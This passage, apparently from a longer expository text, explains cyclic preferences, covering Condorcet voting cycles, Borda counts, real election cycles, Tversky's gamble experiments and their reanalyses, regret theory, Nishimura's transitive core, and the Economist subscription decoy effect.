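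Rules that allow ties can also fail in another way. Suppose one option beats another only if every voter prefers it, and the two tie otherwise. This rule never produces a loop of outright wins. But if one voter ranks the options A, B, C and another ranks them C, A, B, then A beats B while C ties with both. No scores fit this result, just as none fit the employee's options in the fire.

Condorcet's rankings appear in the standard proof of the theorem. Call a group of voters decisive if it gets its way on every pair about which its members agree. By unanimity, all the voters together are decisive. Now split a decisive group into two parts. Let one part rank the options A, B, C and the other B, C, A, while everyone outside the group has the ranking C, A, B. The whole group prefers B to C, so the result puts B above C. There are then two possibilities:

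- The result puts A above C. The part with the ranking A, B, C has got its way, although everyone else prefers C to A.
- The result puts C above A or level with it. Since B is above C, an order must put B above A. The part with the ranking B, C, A has got its way, although everyone else prefers A to B.

A separate step shows that any group that prevails in this way on one pair prevails on every pair. One of the two parts is therefore decisive by itself, and repeated splitting leaves a single decisive voter, a dictator. Majority rule avoids this result because it can rank B above C and C above A without ranking B above A.

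The theorem also has a probabilistic version. Hazła and colleagues cite results showing that, for three options and random rankings, the further a reasonable pairwise rule is from having a dictator, the higher the guaranteed minimum chance of a cycle.

Rules based on points avoid cycles by giving up independence. In the rule named after Jean-Charles de Borda, a contemporary of Condorcet, a candidate gets one point for every candidate ranked below them on each ballot. Barbaro and Kurella give an example in which 60 per cent of voters have the ranking A, B, C and 40 per cent have B, C, A. For every 100 voters, the points are:

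- A: 60 × 2 + 40 × 0 = 120
- B: 60 × 1 + 40 × 2 = 140
- C: 60 × 0 + 40 × 1 = 40

A candidate's Borda total is the number of votes they receive in all their pairwise contests, so the Borda count ranks candidates by their average margins, with the whole field as the reference group. B comes first because every voter prefers B to C, even though A beats B by 60 votes to 40. If C withdraws, A wins by 60 points to 40.

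Barbaro and Kurella explain that one could defend this result by pointing out that the minority ranks C between B and A, which may mean that it prefers B to A more strongly than the majority prefers A to B. But this is only a guess, since a ranking doesn't show how strongly a voter prefers one option to another.

### How often random rankings cycle

To estimate how common cycles are, people usually start by giving every voter a random ranking, with all rankings equally likely. Three candidates can be ranked in six ways, so three voters can have 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations of rankings. A cycle occurs only if the voters have Condorcet's three rankings, one each, or the reverse of all three. Each set can be assigned to the voters in six ways, so 12 of the 216 combinations, or 5.6 per cent, produce a cycle.

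As the number of voters grows, the chance of a Condorcet winner among three candidates approaches 91.2 per cent, and the chance of a cycle approaches 8.8 per cent. The chance of a winner falls to about 51 per cent with ten candidates and 26 per cent with 27, and it tends to zero as the number of candidates grows.

If three fair coin tosses decided the three contests, cycles would occur 25 per cent of the time. They are rarer in random elections because each voter's preferences are linked. Three rankings put A above B, and only one of them (A, B, C) also puts B above C. A voter who prefers A to B is therefore more likely to prefer C to B than B to C, so majorities for A over B and for B over C occur together less often than they would with coin tosses.

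This protection disappears when every contest is nearly tied. Hazła and colleagues prove that if all the margins are tiny compared with the square root of the number of voters, such as at most ten votes among a million voters, every pattern of winners is about equally likely. Six of the eight patterns for three candidates are orders, so the chance of a Condorcet winner falls to 75 per cent. With ten candidates, it falls from 51 per cent to about 2 per cent. In the three-candidate case, this happens because the three margins together follow a bell-shaped distribution that favours orders overall but is almost flat around its centre, where all the margins are close to zero.

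### Cycles in real elections

Real voters do not choose their rankings at random. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) checked large collections of ranked ballots for Condorcet winners. Barbaro and Kurella derived rankings from surveys of 424,413 people, who rated parties or candidates on an 11-point scale after national elections.

| Votes | Number | Without a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| US ranked-ballot elections | 538 | 2 |
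| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 14 |
| Australian state and mayoral elections | 328 | 0 |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 5,884 |
| Surveys of national elections in 59 countries | 253 | 1 |

Two of the US elections lacked a Condorcet winner. With three candidates and random rankings in each, about 47 would have. In another count, *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation on Ranked-Choice Electoral Outcomes* (2023) found that 13 of 1,171 elections had no Condorcet winner.

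The online polls are smaller than public elections. Those with a Condorcet winner averaged only 33 ballots for nine options. Ties are common in such small votes, and a tie can prevent a Condorcet winner without any cycle. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) separates ties from cycles in a mixed collection that includes sports results and rankings of cities. In 86 per cent of these "elections" one option beats all the others, and in another 8 per cent some option ties at least once but never loses. In the remaining 6 per cent every option loses to at least one other, so there must be a cycle. Among the city rankings, the share in which every option loses to another is 35 per cent.

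In *On the empirical relevance of Condorcet's paradox* (2014), van Deemen considered it unsettled whether the paradox mattered in practice. The surveys now show fairly clearly that cycles are rare in national elections. The one apparent cycle, in Peru's 2011 presidential election, is weak evidence. When Barbaro and Kurella repeatedly resampled the respondents, 73.9 per cent of the samples gave an order, and the cycle disappeared once they corrected for under-represented groups. Of the 8,099 triples of parties or candidates in all the surveys, only five formed cycles. These results do not cover contests between individual candidates within districts.

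Voters' rankings are not perfectly single-peaked, and in a large survey nearly every possible ranking occurs. Majority votes still usually produce an order because few people rank the middle party last. The closest contest was in the Netherlands in 2017, between the GreenLeft party, the centrist D66 and the conservative VVD. D66 beat the VVD by 342 to 327, and the VVD beat GreenLeft by 376 to 368. Sixteen extra respondents could reverse both results, which could create a cycle, but all 16 would need to rank GreenLeft first, the VVD second and D66, the middle party, last. Only 50 of the 938 respondents had that ranking.

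Oakland, California, had a real cycle in a 2022 election for its school board. McCune (2023), in *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election*, gives the pairwise results:

- Hutchinson beat Resnick by 12,421 to 12,165, a margin of 256.
- Resnick beat Manigo by 12,352 to 11,753, a margin of 599.
- Manigo beat Hutchinson by 11,370 to 11,322, a margin of 48.

The cycle sum is 903, which is the 9,711 voters whose rankings follow the cycle minus the 8,808 whose rankings run against it. Voters who named only one candidate add nothing to the sum. Each of the three candidates came last on more than 5,000 of the ballots that ranked at least two, so no left-right line comes close to fitting this electorate.

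Hutchinson won under the city's rule, which eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes and transfers those ballots. Manigo was eliminated first, with only 37 fewer first-place votes than Hutchinson. If Resnick had not stood, Manigo would have won. Resnick, who briefly held the seat because of a counting error, had the highest average margin of the three.

The other US cycle, in a 2021 Minneapolis council election, involved only the top three candidates. Arab beat Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. All three beat the other two candidates by more than 2,000 votes, and those two can be ranked in order below them. McCune cautions that voters could rank only three of the five candidates, and that the cycle might have disappeared if they had ranked all five.

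### Several criteria in one mind

When a person compares options on several criteria, their preferences can cycle just as an electorate's can. The mathematician Kenneth May studied this by asking students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth. Suppose the partners rank X, Y, Z for intelligence; Y, Z, X for looks; and Z, X, Y for wealth. These are Condorcet's rankings, with criteria in place of voters. Someone who always picks the partner who is better on two of the three criteria will choose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (1954), May used such evidence to argue that in many economic situations no utility scale describes people's preferences, even approximately.

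Muñoz, in *Sources of Transitivity*, gives an example with numbers, in which three philosophers receive scores for their work:

| | Depth | Elegance | Funniness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | 10 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| Ellie | 5 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Fumi | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Ranking by total score puts Dina first, Ellie second and Fumi third. Comparing them in pairs, with the win going to whoever scores higher on more criteria, produces a cycle. Dina beats Ellie on depth and funniness, Ellie beats Fumi on depth and elegance, and Fumi beats Dina on elegance and funniness. Each person's scores are the same in every comparison, so the cycle doesn't require anyone's merit to depend on who they are compared with.

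Adding scores cannot produce a cycle, because each option gets a single total. In the example, Dina leads Ellie by 4, Ellie leads Fumi by 4 and Dina leads Fumi by 8. Majority rule replaces the difference on each criterion with +1 or −1. Depth then counts as +1 for Dina over Ellie, +1 for Ellie over Fumi and only +1 for Dina over Fumi, so the first two leads no longer add up to the third.

Muñoz does not recommend majority rule for values, because it ignores how much better one option is. Fumi would still beat Dina even if Dina's score for depth were a million. This objection is serious if the scores share a common unit. If they don't, the totals depend on which units we choose. If we measure elegance in units a tenth the size, the elegance scores become 0, 20 and 10, and the totals become 11 for Dina, 25 for Ellie and 12 for Fumi. Dina drops from first place to last. The majority comparisons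 stay the same, because they use only the order on each criterion.

Arrow raised the same difficulty about people, arguing that it makes no sense to add one person's utility to another's. His theorem also applies to criteria. Suppose someone has only a ranking on each criterion and compares each pair of options using only how the criteria rank that pair. They can guarantee an order by letting one criterion decide everything. If no criterion decides everything, and they never prefer an option that every criterion ranks lower, some sets of options will leave them without an order. Someone who can say how much elegance is worth a given loss of depth has more than rankings, and can add the criteria together.

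## Gambles that differ by small steps: Tversky's experiment and what followed

People who can trade one criterion off against another may still have cyclic preferences if they ignore small differences. Tversky tested this in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) with five gambles, each offering a chance to win a single prize and otherwise nothing.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
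|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each step from a to e lowers the prize by 25 cents and raises the chance of winning by 1/24, or about four percentage points. The average winnings rise with each step, so ranking the gambles by average winnings puts e first and a last. Participants saw the prize as a number but the chance only as the black part of a disc, so they could compare prizes at a glance but could not calculate averages.

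### The experiment

Tversky expected only some people to ignore small differences in the chance of winning, and used a first session to find them. Eighteen Harvard undergraduates chose three times between each pair of neighbouring gambles, and three times between a and e. To qualify, a student had to prefer the higher prize in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs but prefer e to a. Eight students qualified. About three would have been expected to qualify if everyone had chosen by coin toss.

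The eight participants came back once a week for five weeks. They chose between the gambles in each of the ten possible pairs 20 times, with other gambles mixed in so that they would not remember their earlier answers. At the end of each session, they played one of their chosen gambles for real money. The table shows how often participant 1 chose the gamble in the row over the gamble in the column.

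| | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 75% | 70% | 45% | 15% |
| b | | 85% | 65% | 40% |
| c | | | 80% | 60% |
| d | | | | 85% |

This student mostly chose the higher prize when the gambles were one or two steps apart, and the higher chance of winning when they were three or four steps apart. Each gamble therefore beats two of the others and loses to two, and five of the ten triples are cyclic, the most that five options allow. The gambles' group scores are close, with each one's average share against the other four between 46 and 54 per cent.

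Six of the eight students had cycles in their majority choices, all in the direction Tversky predicted. One of the eight later described picking the higher prize when the chances were close and the higher chance when they were far apart, but was not sure whether this could lead to cycles. The students were almost certain that their preferences were transitive.

### Ignoring small differences

Tversky had designed the gambles around a simple rule, the lexicographic semiorder. A person who follows it first compares the gambles' chances of winning. If the chances differ by more than some threshold, the person chooses the gamble with the higher chance. Otherwise, the person chooses the one with the higher prize. With a threshold of 2/24, the rule reproduces all ten of participant 1's majority choices.

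The threshold also determines how many triples are cyclic. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) lists three for Tversky's gambles if the person ignores differences in chance of one step, five if they ignore up to two steps, and three if they ignore up to three. Someone who ignores no differences always picks the higher chance, and someone who ignores up to all four steps always picks the higher prize, so both people's preferences are ordered.

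Cycles can also arise when a person adds up the two criteria instead of letting one decide. Suppose someone regards an extra 1/24 of a chance as worth 30 cents of prize. If they count every difference, e leads c by 10 cents, c leads a by 10 cents and e leads a by 20 cents, so the margins are additive. But if they ignore differences in chance of up to 2/24, the margins become:

- a over c: 50 cents, because a's prize is higher and the difference in chance doesn't count.
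- c over e: 50 cents, for the same reason.
- e over a: 20 cents, because the difference of 4/24 does count. It is worth $1.20, which outweighs the $1 difference in prizes.

The cycle sum is 50 + 50 + 20 = 120 cents, which is the total value of the two differences the person ignored (60 cents each).

If people follow such a rule, the spacing of the gambles should matter. Tversky checked this with 36 other students. Thirteen of them met the screening criterion with the original gambles. Six met it when the chances of winning were 2/24 apart instead of 1/24, and eight met it when the prizes were smaller and only 10 cents apart. If all 36 had chosen by tossing a coin, five or six would be expected to meet it. These results fit the rule, since larger steps in chance are harder to ignore and smaller steps in prize give less reason to choose by prize.

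In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants with percentile scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. Tversky estimated each student's threshold for intellectual ability from a first session, then designed the applicants' profiles around it. Among the 15 students who passed the screening, 30.7 per cent of triples were cyclic. The best-fitting model without cycles in the underlying preferences predicted 19.9 per cent, and the threshold rule predicted 30.2 per cent. However, Tversky had told the students that intellectual ability mattered most and that the scores might not be perfectly reliable, which encouraged them to use the rule.

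Tversky suggests that the same thing happens when people buy cars. A buyer who intends to pay $2,089 for the simplest model adds power steering for $78, a radio for $47 and power brakes for $64, because each sum looks small beside the price of the car. The final price is $2,593. The buyer may then prefer the simplest car to the one with all the extras, although each extra seemed worth buying.

Tversky doubted that such behaviour was necessarily irrational, even though a trader could exploit it. Ignoring small differences saves effort and usually leads to a choice close to what the person wants. Tversky had deliberately chosen gambles for which this approach would fail.

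### Cyclic preferences or changing ones

The students did not always give the same answer to the same question, so the cycles were in their majority choices. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) argue that such cycles do not show that anyone had cyclic preferences. They imagine a student who meets an adviser three times a week and offers a choice of two places each time. The adviser picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each 20 times out of 30.

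The adviser chooses this way because she teaches in a different building each day and always picks the nearer place. Ranking the places by distance on each of the three days gives Condorcet's three rankings, with days in place of voters, so each of these choices is the nearer place on two days out of three.

Regenwetter and colleagues therefore ask whether a mixture of consistent orders could have produced the data. If so, by the test from the first section, P(A,B) + P(B,C) − P(A,C) must never exceed 1. Participant 1 breaks this limit in six cases, but the highest sum is only 1.15. With 20 trials per pair, a deviation this small could easily be due to chance (p = 0.34). So even the data from the participant with the most cyclic triples possible provide little evidence against changing but consistent preferences.

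Participant 3 is harder to explain. This student chose d over e in all 20 trials and a over d in 12 of them. If the student had a consistent order on every trial, then d always ranked above e, and a ranked above d about 60 per cent of the time. The student should therefore have chosen a over e at least 60 per cent of the time, but did so in only 5 of 20 trials. Regenwetter and colleagues report a significant violation for only this one of the eight participants, and they suggest that even this might be chance, because Tversky had selected the eight from a larger group.

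They also repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students. Each student chose 20 times between the gambles in every pair from three sets: Tversky's gambles in 2007 dollars, gambles with equal average winnings, and gambles with prizes such as sandwiches and film rentals. Only two of the 54 data sets, both from the same student, differed significantly from a mixture of orders. At the 5 per cent level, chance alone would produce two or three. The test was fairly sensitive. It detected about 77 per cent of violations in simulated data where the true choice probabilities were picked at random from those that no mixture can produce.

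But passing the test doesn't show that a person's preferences are transitive. Suppose the adviser's preferences always formed a cycle, in one direction two thirds of the time and in the other direction one third of the time. The student would record the same 20 choices out of 30 for each pair, and could not use the frequencies alone to tell this adviser from the one who picks the nearest place. Regenwetter and colleagues acknowledge that a mixture of intransitive preferences might fit their data, but they prefer the simpler explanation.

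### Later tests

Researchers have also disagreed about how to test whether a person's majority choices contain a cycle, which would violate weak stochastic transitivity. Tversky's test rejected weak stochastic transitivity for five of the eight participants. In 1985 Iverson and Falmagne showed that the test used the wrong probability distribution, and with a corrected test they could reject transitivity for only one participant. Ranyard and colleagues applied a more accurate version of the test and rejected transitivity for three.

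Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober (2014), in *Transitive in our preferences, but transitive in different ways*, instead measured how strongly the data favour one model over another. According to Ranyard and colleagues, they compared each kind of transitivity with a model that allows any choice probabilities. The table gives the number of Tversky's eight participants for whom each analysis found significant or strong evidence against transitivity.

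| Analysis | Against an order in majority choices | Against a mixture of orders |
|---|---|---|
| Original test, 1969 | 5 | not tested |
| Corrected test, 1985 | 1 | not tested |
| Test of mixtures, 2011 | not tested | 1 |
| Comparison of models, 2014 | 6 | 3 |
| More accurate corrected test, 2024 | 3 | not tested |

Depending on the analysis, between one and six of the eight people show apparent cycles. The model comparison probably finds more violations because, unlike the significance tests, it does not start from the hypothesis that transitivity holds.

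Across four replications of the gamble experiment, model comparisons gave strong evidence against weak stochastic transitivity for just over 20 per cent of participants, and against a mixture of orders for about a quarter. These are the best available estimates for this kind of gamble, but they don't show how common cyclic preferences are in general, because the gambles were designed to produce cycles and some of the studies selected participants who seemed likely to show them.

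Other studies found far fewer violations. Birnbaum (2023), in *Dominance and transitivity*, had 220 people answer every question four times, again used the repeats to allow for errors, and found a rate of about 3 per cent. *Risky decision making* lists three earlier attempts to replicate Tversky's experiment that did not reproduce the pattern.

Ranyard and colleagues also tested whether people ignore small differences. In their alternative model, people take every difference into account, but the advantage of the higher prize shrinks steadily as the gambles get farther apart. For participant 1, the log-odds of choosing the higher prize are about 1.54 for neighbouring gambles and fall by 0.98 with each further step. The table compares the model's predictions with the participant's actual choices, averaged over all pairs at each distance.

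| Steps apart | Higher prize chosen | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 82% |
| 2 | 65% | 64% |
| 3 | 43% | 40% |
| 4 | 15% | 20% |

Here one gamble's lead over another shrinks as the number of steps between them grows, and then changes sign, which produces the cycles. If margins were additive, the lead over a gamble two steps away would be the sum of the two one-step leads, and so larger than either.

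In Tversky's data and four replications, this model allowed for cycles and fitted significantly better than the threshold model for about 20 per cent of all participants. At least some people therefore seem to weigh prizes against chances even when the differences are small. *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences* (Ranyard, Montgomery, Konstantinidis and Taylor, 2020) had earlier found that many participants without cycles followed an even simpler rule, such as always choosing the higher prize.

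Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) combined response times with choice frequencies to identify a person's preference in some pairs without assuming a particular form for the errors. People usually answer easy questions faster and more consistently than hard ones, so the time a choice takes helps show how strong the preference behind it is. Applying this method to two existing experiments, they concluded that a substantial proportion of the cycles reflected real preferences and that no model of transitive preferences with noisy choices could explain these cycles.

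Taken together, the later studies make it likely that some people have cyclic preferences over gambles like Tversky's. Most people's choices fit an order, and the number of exceptions found depends heavily on the gambles, the participants and the standard of proof.

### Comparing one criterion at a time

Both the threshold rule and the model with steadily changing leads compare options criterion by criterion. Tversky proposed a general version, the additive-difference model. The margin between options x and y is

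m(x,y) = f₁(u₁(x) − u₁(y)) + f₂(u₂(x) − u₂(y)) + …

Here u₁(x) is the value of x on the first criterion, and f₁ turns a difference on that criterion into an advantage or disadvantage. Each f is continuous and increasing, and reversing a difference reverses its effect, so f(−d) = −f(d). If every f multiplies the difference by a constant, the margins are additive, and each option has a total score. The threshold rule is a limiting case, in which f is zero for small differences and then jumps.

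Tversky proved when this model is free of cycles for all the values that the criteria can take:

- With one criterion, it never produces a cycle.
- With two criteria, it is free of cycles only if f₁ and f₂ are the same function, apart from a change of units.
- With three or more, it is free of cycles only if every f multiplies by a constant.

The case of two criteria shows again that an order does not require additive margins. If both functions cube the difference, an advantage of 3 on one criterion and a disadvantage of 2 on the other give a margin of 27 − 8 = 19. The option with the larger advantage always wins, and it is also the option with the higher total, so the preferences cannot cycle. But the margins are not additive, because two successive leads of 1 on the same criterion make a lead of 2, and its cube is 8 rather than 1 + 1.

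With three criteria, two small disadvantages can stand against one large advantage, and the total no longer decides. Take these scores:

| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

A leads B by 2 on the first criterion and trails by 1 on each of the others. Adding these differences gives a tie, but cubing them first gives 8 − 1 − 1 = 6, so A beats B. By the same calculation, B beats C and C beats A. Choosing the option that is better on most criteria produces the opposite cycle, because B is better than A on two of the three.

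The economist Yew-Kwang Ng studied what happens when people ignore small differences on each criterion but count larger ones in full. Klimenko restates Ng's result for different numbers of criteria.

With one criterion, only the ties fail to be transitive. Suppose the options score 1, 2 and 3, and the person ignores differences of up to 1.5. Then 1 ties with 2, and 2 ties with 3, but 3 beats 1. The employee's options in the fire follow the same pattern. Wins can't form a loop, because the winner always has the higher score.

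With two criteria and equal thresholds on a common scale, a loop can contain two wins and a tie. Let A score (0, 4), B score (1, 0) and C score (3, 2), with differences of up to 2 ignored. A beats B by 4 on the second criterion, and C beats A by 3 on the first. But C only ties with B, because its lead of 2 on each criterion is too small to count. As with two cubed differences, a full cycle is impossible here because every win goes to the option with the higher total.

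Full cycles can occur with two criteria if the thresholds are unequal, as in the example with a, c and e, where the person ignored small differences in chance but not in prize. With three or more criteria, they can occur even if the thresholds are equal. In the last table, someone who ignores differences of up to 1.5 notices only the differences of 2, which favour A over B, B over C and C over A.

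Klimenko concludes that cycles are the normal result of ignoring small differences when several criteria matter. Ignoring small differences can produce cycles, but how often it does depends on how often people meet options that differ by such small steps, and Tversky had to construct his carefully.

### Regret theory

Regret theory, which Loomes and Sugden proposed in 1982, also compares gambles part by part. The parts are states of the world, meaning the different ways that chance can turn out. In each state, a person compares what they would receive with what the other gamble would have paid. If state s has probability p(s), and A pays an amount worth u(A,s) in that state, a common form of the theory sets

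m(A,B) = p(1)·Q(u(A,1) − u(B,1)) + p(2)·Q(u(A,2) − u(B,2)) + …

The function Q measures how strongly a difference affects the choice. If Q multiplies every difference by the same number, the person prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Regret theory usually assumes that large differences count disproportionately, because missing a large gain hurts more than twice as much as missing a gain half that size.

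Suppose the three criteria in the last table are equally likely states and each point is worth £10. A then pays £30, £20 or £10 depending on the state, and B pays £10, £30 or £20. Choosing B risks missing out on £20 in the first state, while choosing A risks missing out on only £10 in either of the others. If Q squares each difference and keeps its sign, the margin in points is (4 − 1 − 1)/3 = 2/3 in favour of A. B leads C and C leads A by the same amount.

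All three gambles offer the same prizes with the same probabilities, so any theory that values each gamble by its own prizes and probabilities must treat them as equal. The cycle comes entirely from how the gambles' prizes compare in each state.

Birnbaum and Schmidt (2010) class regret theory as an additive-difference model, so we can also use Tversky's theorem to work out when it cycles. With two equally likely states, there are no cycles, because the same function, Q, applies to both. With three or more states and a wide enough range of prizes, some gambles will form a cycle unless Q multiplies all differences by a constant. If large differences count disproportionately, the cycle in this example favors the gamble in each pair that is less likely to pay more, as did most of the cycles in Butler and Pogrebna's experiment with lotteries built like dice.

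That agreement doesn't establish the theory. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo (2014) conclude from their own data that a realistic model must allow the payoffs of a single gamble to affect one another, but may not need to give up transitivity.

### Finding an order beneath cyclic choices

A policymaker who wants to make someone better off cannot simply follow that person's preferences if they are cyclic, because every swap around the loop would count as an improvement, yet the last one would return the person to the start. Nishimura (2012), in *The transitive core*, looks for the part of a preference relation that one can safely treat as evidence of what is better for the person.

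In the transitive core, x ranks at least as high as y if x does at least as well as y against every option: x beats everything that y beats, and beats or ties with everything that y ties with. These options include x and y themselves, so the core never ranks x above an option that the person prefers to x. If we count only wins, ties and losses, the core keeps exactly the comparisons that no choice of reference group can reverse.

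Tversky's participant 6 gives a useful example. The table shows which gamble this student chose more often in each pair.

| | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | win | win | win | loss |
| b | loss | – | win | win | win |
| c | loss | loss | – | win | win |
| d | loss | loss | loss | – | win |
| e | win | loss | loss | loss | – |

The choices follow the order of the prizes, except that e beats a. In the core, b ranks above c because b beats c, both lose to a, and both beat d and e. In the same way, c ranks above d. But a does not rank above b, because a loses to e while b beats e, and d does not rank above e, because e beats a while d loses to a. The core therefore contains the order b, c, d and leaves a and e unranked.

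Tiers would have put all five gambles in a single tier, because a chain of wins leads from each gamble to every other. The core keeps more of the order by checking each pair separately, but for participant 1 it ranks no gamble above another. Each gamble beats the next two around a circle, so in any pair, the loser does better than the winner against some third gamble.

The core can also recover an order hidden by ties. In the example with scores of 1, 2 and 3, the person treats 2 and 3 as equal, but the core ranks 3 above 2 because 3 beats 1 while 2 only ties with 1. It also ranks 2 above 1, because 2 ties with 3 while 1 loses to 3, so the order of the original scores is restored.

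Nishimura shows that the core is the only rule that meets six requirements. The rule must never rank x at least as high as y if the person strictly prefers y, and it must keep every preference that is not part of a cycle. Renaming the options must not matter, and reversing all the preferences must reverse the ranking. If x ranks at least as high as y, removing other options must not change this. If x ranks at least as high as y in every set of three options that contains both, it must also do so in the whole set.

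These requirements explain why the core leaves the options in a simple cycle of three unranked. Renaming the options turns the cycle into itself, so a rule that kept one preference would have to keep all three, and the result would not be an order. Nishimura considers it cautious to leave such options unranked. Someone who knew why the person's preferences cycled might be able to rank more of the options.

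Nishimura and Ok (2018), in *Preference Structures*, describe a person's preferences with two relations. The first contains the comparisons the person finds easy, such as $10 for certain over $5 for certain. It is transitive but may leave many pairs unranked. The second contains what the person chooses in every pair, including the hard ones, so it is complete, but it may have cycles.

The two relations must be consistent with each other. If the person is sure that x is better than y, they must choose x over y, and if they are sure that the two are equally good, their choices must treat them as equal. A hard comparison and an easy one can also together determine a third choice. Suppose someone hesitates between a and e but chooses e, and is sure that a is better than a gamble with the same chance of winning as a but a prize of $4.90. They must then choose e over that gamble too. The same holds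 if the easy comparison comes first and the hard one second.

For participant 6, the core meets all these conditions, so b, c, d could be the order the student was sure about. In general, the core is the largest relation that links easy and hard comparisons in this way. But it cannot always serve as the sure relation, because it may rank options the person treats as equal, as it does with the scores of 2 and 3.

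Nishimura and Ok also propose a rule for how such a person chooses from more than two options. The person first removes every option they are sure is worse than another. From the rest, they may choose anything in the top cycle, the smallest group whose members all beat everything outside it. If participant 6 is sure that b is better than c and c is better than d, then c and d are removed. The remaining gambles form a cycle in which a beats b, b beats e and e beats a, so participant 6 may choose any of the three.

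If participant 6 is not sure of any comparison, all five gambles stay in the top cycle. The choices between pairs are the same in both cases, so we can't use them to determine which description is right, but we can use choices from the full set. If participant 6 picked c when all five gambles were available, then under this model they could not have been sure that b was better.

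## A magazine subscription: when a third option changes the order of two others

Tversky's students chose between two gambles at a time. When there are three or more options, one that hardly anyone wants can change how people choose between the others. The best-known example is an offer from *The Economist* that the behavioural economist Dan Ariely described in *Predictably Irrational* (2008). A web subscription cost $59, a print subscription cost $125, and both together also cost $125.

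According to Subscription Insider's *Subscription Price Testing Data from TED*, Ariely showed the full offer to 100 MIT students and a version without the print-only option to 100 others. Klimenko repeated the experiment with a class of 60, half of whom saw each version.

| | Web only | Print and web | Print only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariely, two options | 68% | 32% | – |
| Ariely, three options | 16% | 84% | 0% |
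| Klimenko, two options | 85% | 15% | – |
| Klimenko, three options | 35% | 62% | 3% |

When the only options were web only and print and web, Ariely's students favored web only by about two to one. When print only was also offered, none of them chose it, but they favored print and web over web only by five to one. Psychologists call this the attraction effect, or decoy effect. Print only is the decoy because it is clearly worse than print and web, which offers more for the same price, but not clearly worse than web only, which is cheaper.

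Different students saw the two versions, so the data don't show any individual student switching. But if the two groups were alike, at least 84 − 32 = 52 per cent of Ariely's students would have chosen the web-only subscription from two options and the print-and-web subscription from three. As with the lottery rankings in Butler and Pogrebna's experiment, a mixture of people with fixed orders of preference could not produce these figures.

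*The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* gives two conditions that such choices can break:

- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the ratio between the chances of choosing two options stays the same whatever else is on the menu.
- Regularity: adding an option never raises the chance of choosing one that was already there.

Any choices that break regularity also break independence, but not the other way round. Ariely's figures break both. The ratio of print-and-web choices to web-only choices rises from 0.47 to 5.25, which breaks independence, and the share choosing print and web rises from 32 to 84 per cent, which breaks regularity. Arrow's independence condition for elections differs because it keeps the options fixed and lets voters change how they rank options other than the two being compared, whereas here the person stays the same and the menu changes.

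### How well the results replicate

Kivetz, Netzer and Srinivasan had reported the same effect in 2004 with 59 business students. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) then tested the subscription offer on larger samples of the public in *The Limits of Attraction*. The table shows the share of people who chose print and web.

| Sample | People | Without print only | With print only |
|---|---|---|---|
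| Business students, 2004 | 59 | 43% | 72% |
| Picnickers in Boston | 256 | 26% | 23% |
| Picnickers who could also decline to buy | 259 | 14% | 15% |
| Web users | 2,003 | 25% | 21% |

Among the web users, 18 per cent chose print only, so many were probably answering carelessly. In both versions, though, about one person chose print and web for every three who chose web only, as independence requires. The subscription effect has therefore appeared in three groups of students but not in three larger samples of the public. The reason is unclear, but the original figures are a poor guide to what most customers would do.

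The decoy effect itself is more robust, though its size depends on how the options are presented. Frederick and colleagues offered a 73 per cent chance of $197 or a 28 per cent chance of $516, and used a 23 per cent chance of $507 as a decoy for the second gamble. When people read the chances as numbers, the decoy doubled that gamble's share from 14 to 28 per cent. When they saw the chances as shaded parts of a wheel, its share rose only from 24 to 26 per cent. Of 27 studies in which people could see, taste or touch at least one relevant quality, none found a significant decoy effect. In one, adding a watered-down grape drink seemed to put people off the normal grape drink, whose share fell from 53 to 39 per cent.

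Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, tested 2,293 people on products such as laptops and paper towels. Across 24 conditions, they varied the layout, the order of the options, and whether the products were described with numbers or bar charts. On average, people chose the option with a decoy about 1.5 times as often as its rival, and the difference was significant in 23 conditions. The effect was weaker with bar charts and when the rival stood between the decoy and the option it resembled. For the three products with newly invented figures, the effect was significant in only 11 of the 24 conditions.

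These products were still simple descriptions on a screen. In *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*, Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025) found a decoy effect in 3.6 million wine purchases from British supermarkets, but it shifted preferences by only about 1 per cent. They had to infer each shopper's options from what other customers bought in the same shop on the same day, which may have obscured the effect.

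Violations of regularity seem to be even more limited. The meta-analysis in *Asymmetric Decoy Effects on Lower-Quality Versus Higher-Quality Brands* (Heath and Chatterjee, 1995) found them only when the decoy favoured the higher-quality brand. The subscription offer is of this type, since its decoy favours the more complete and more expensive subscription.

### Margins for price and value

Klimenko explains the subscription choices with margins. The example rounds the prices to $60 and $120, and counts "better" as 1 and "clearly better" as 2. On price, web only is clearly better than the other two, which tie. On value, print is better than web because it is more pleasant to read, and both together are clearly better than either alone.

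| Pair | Price | Value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web only over print and web | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Print and web over print only | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Web only over print only | 2 | −1 | 1 |

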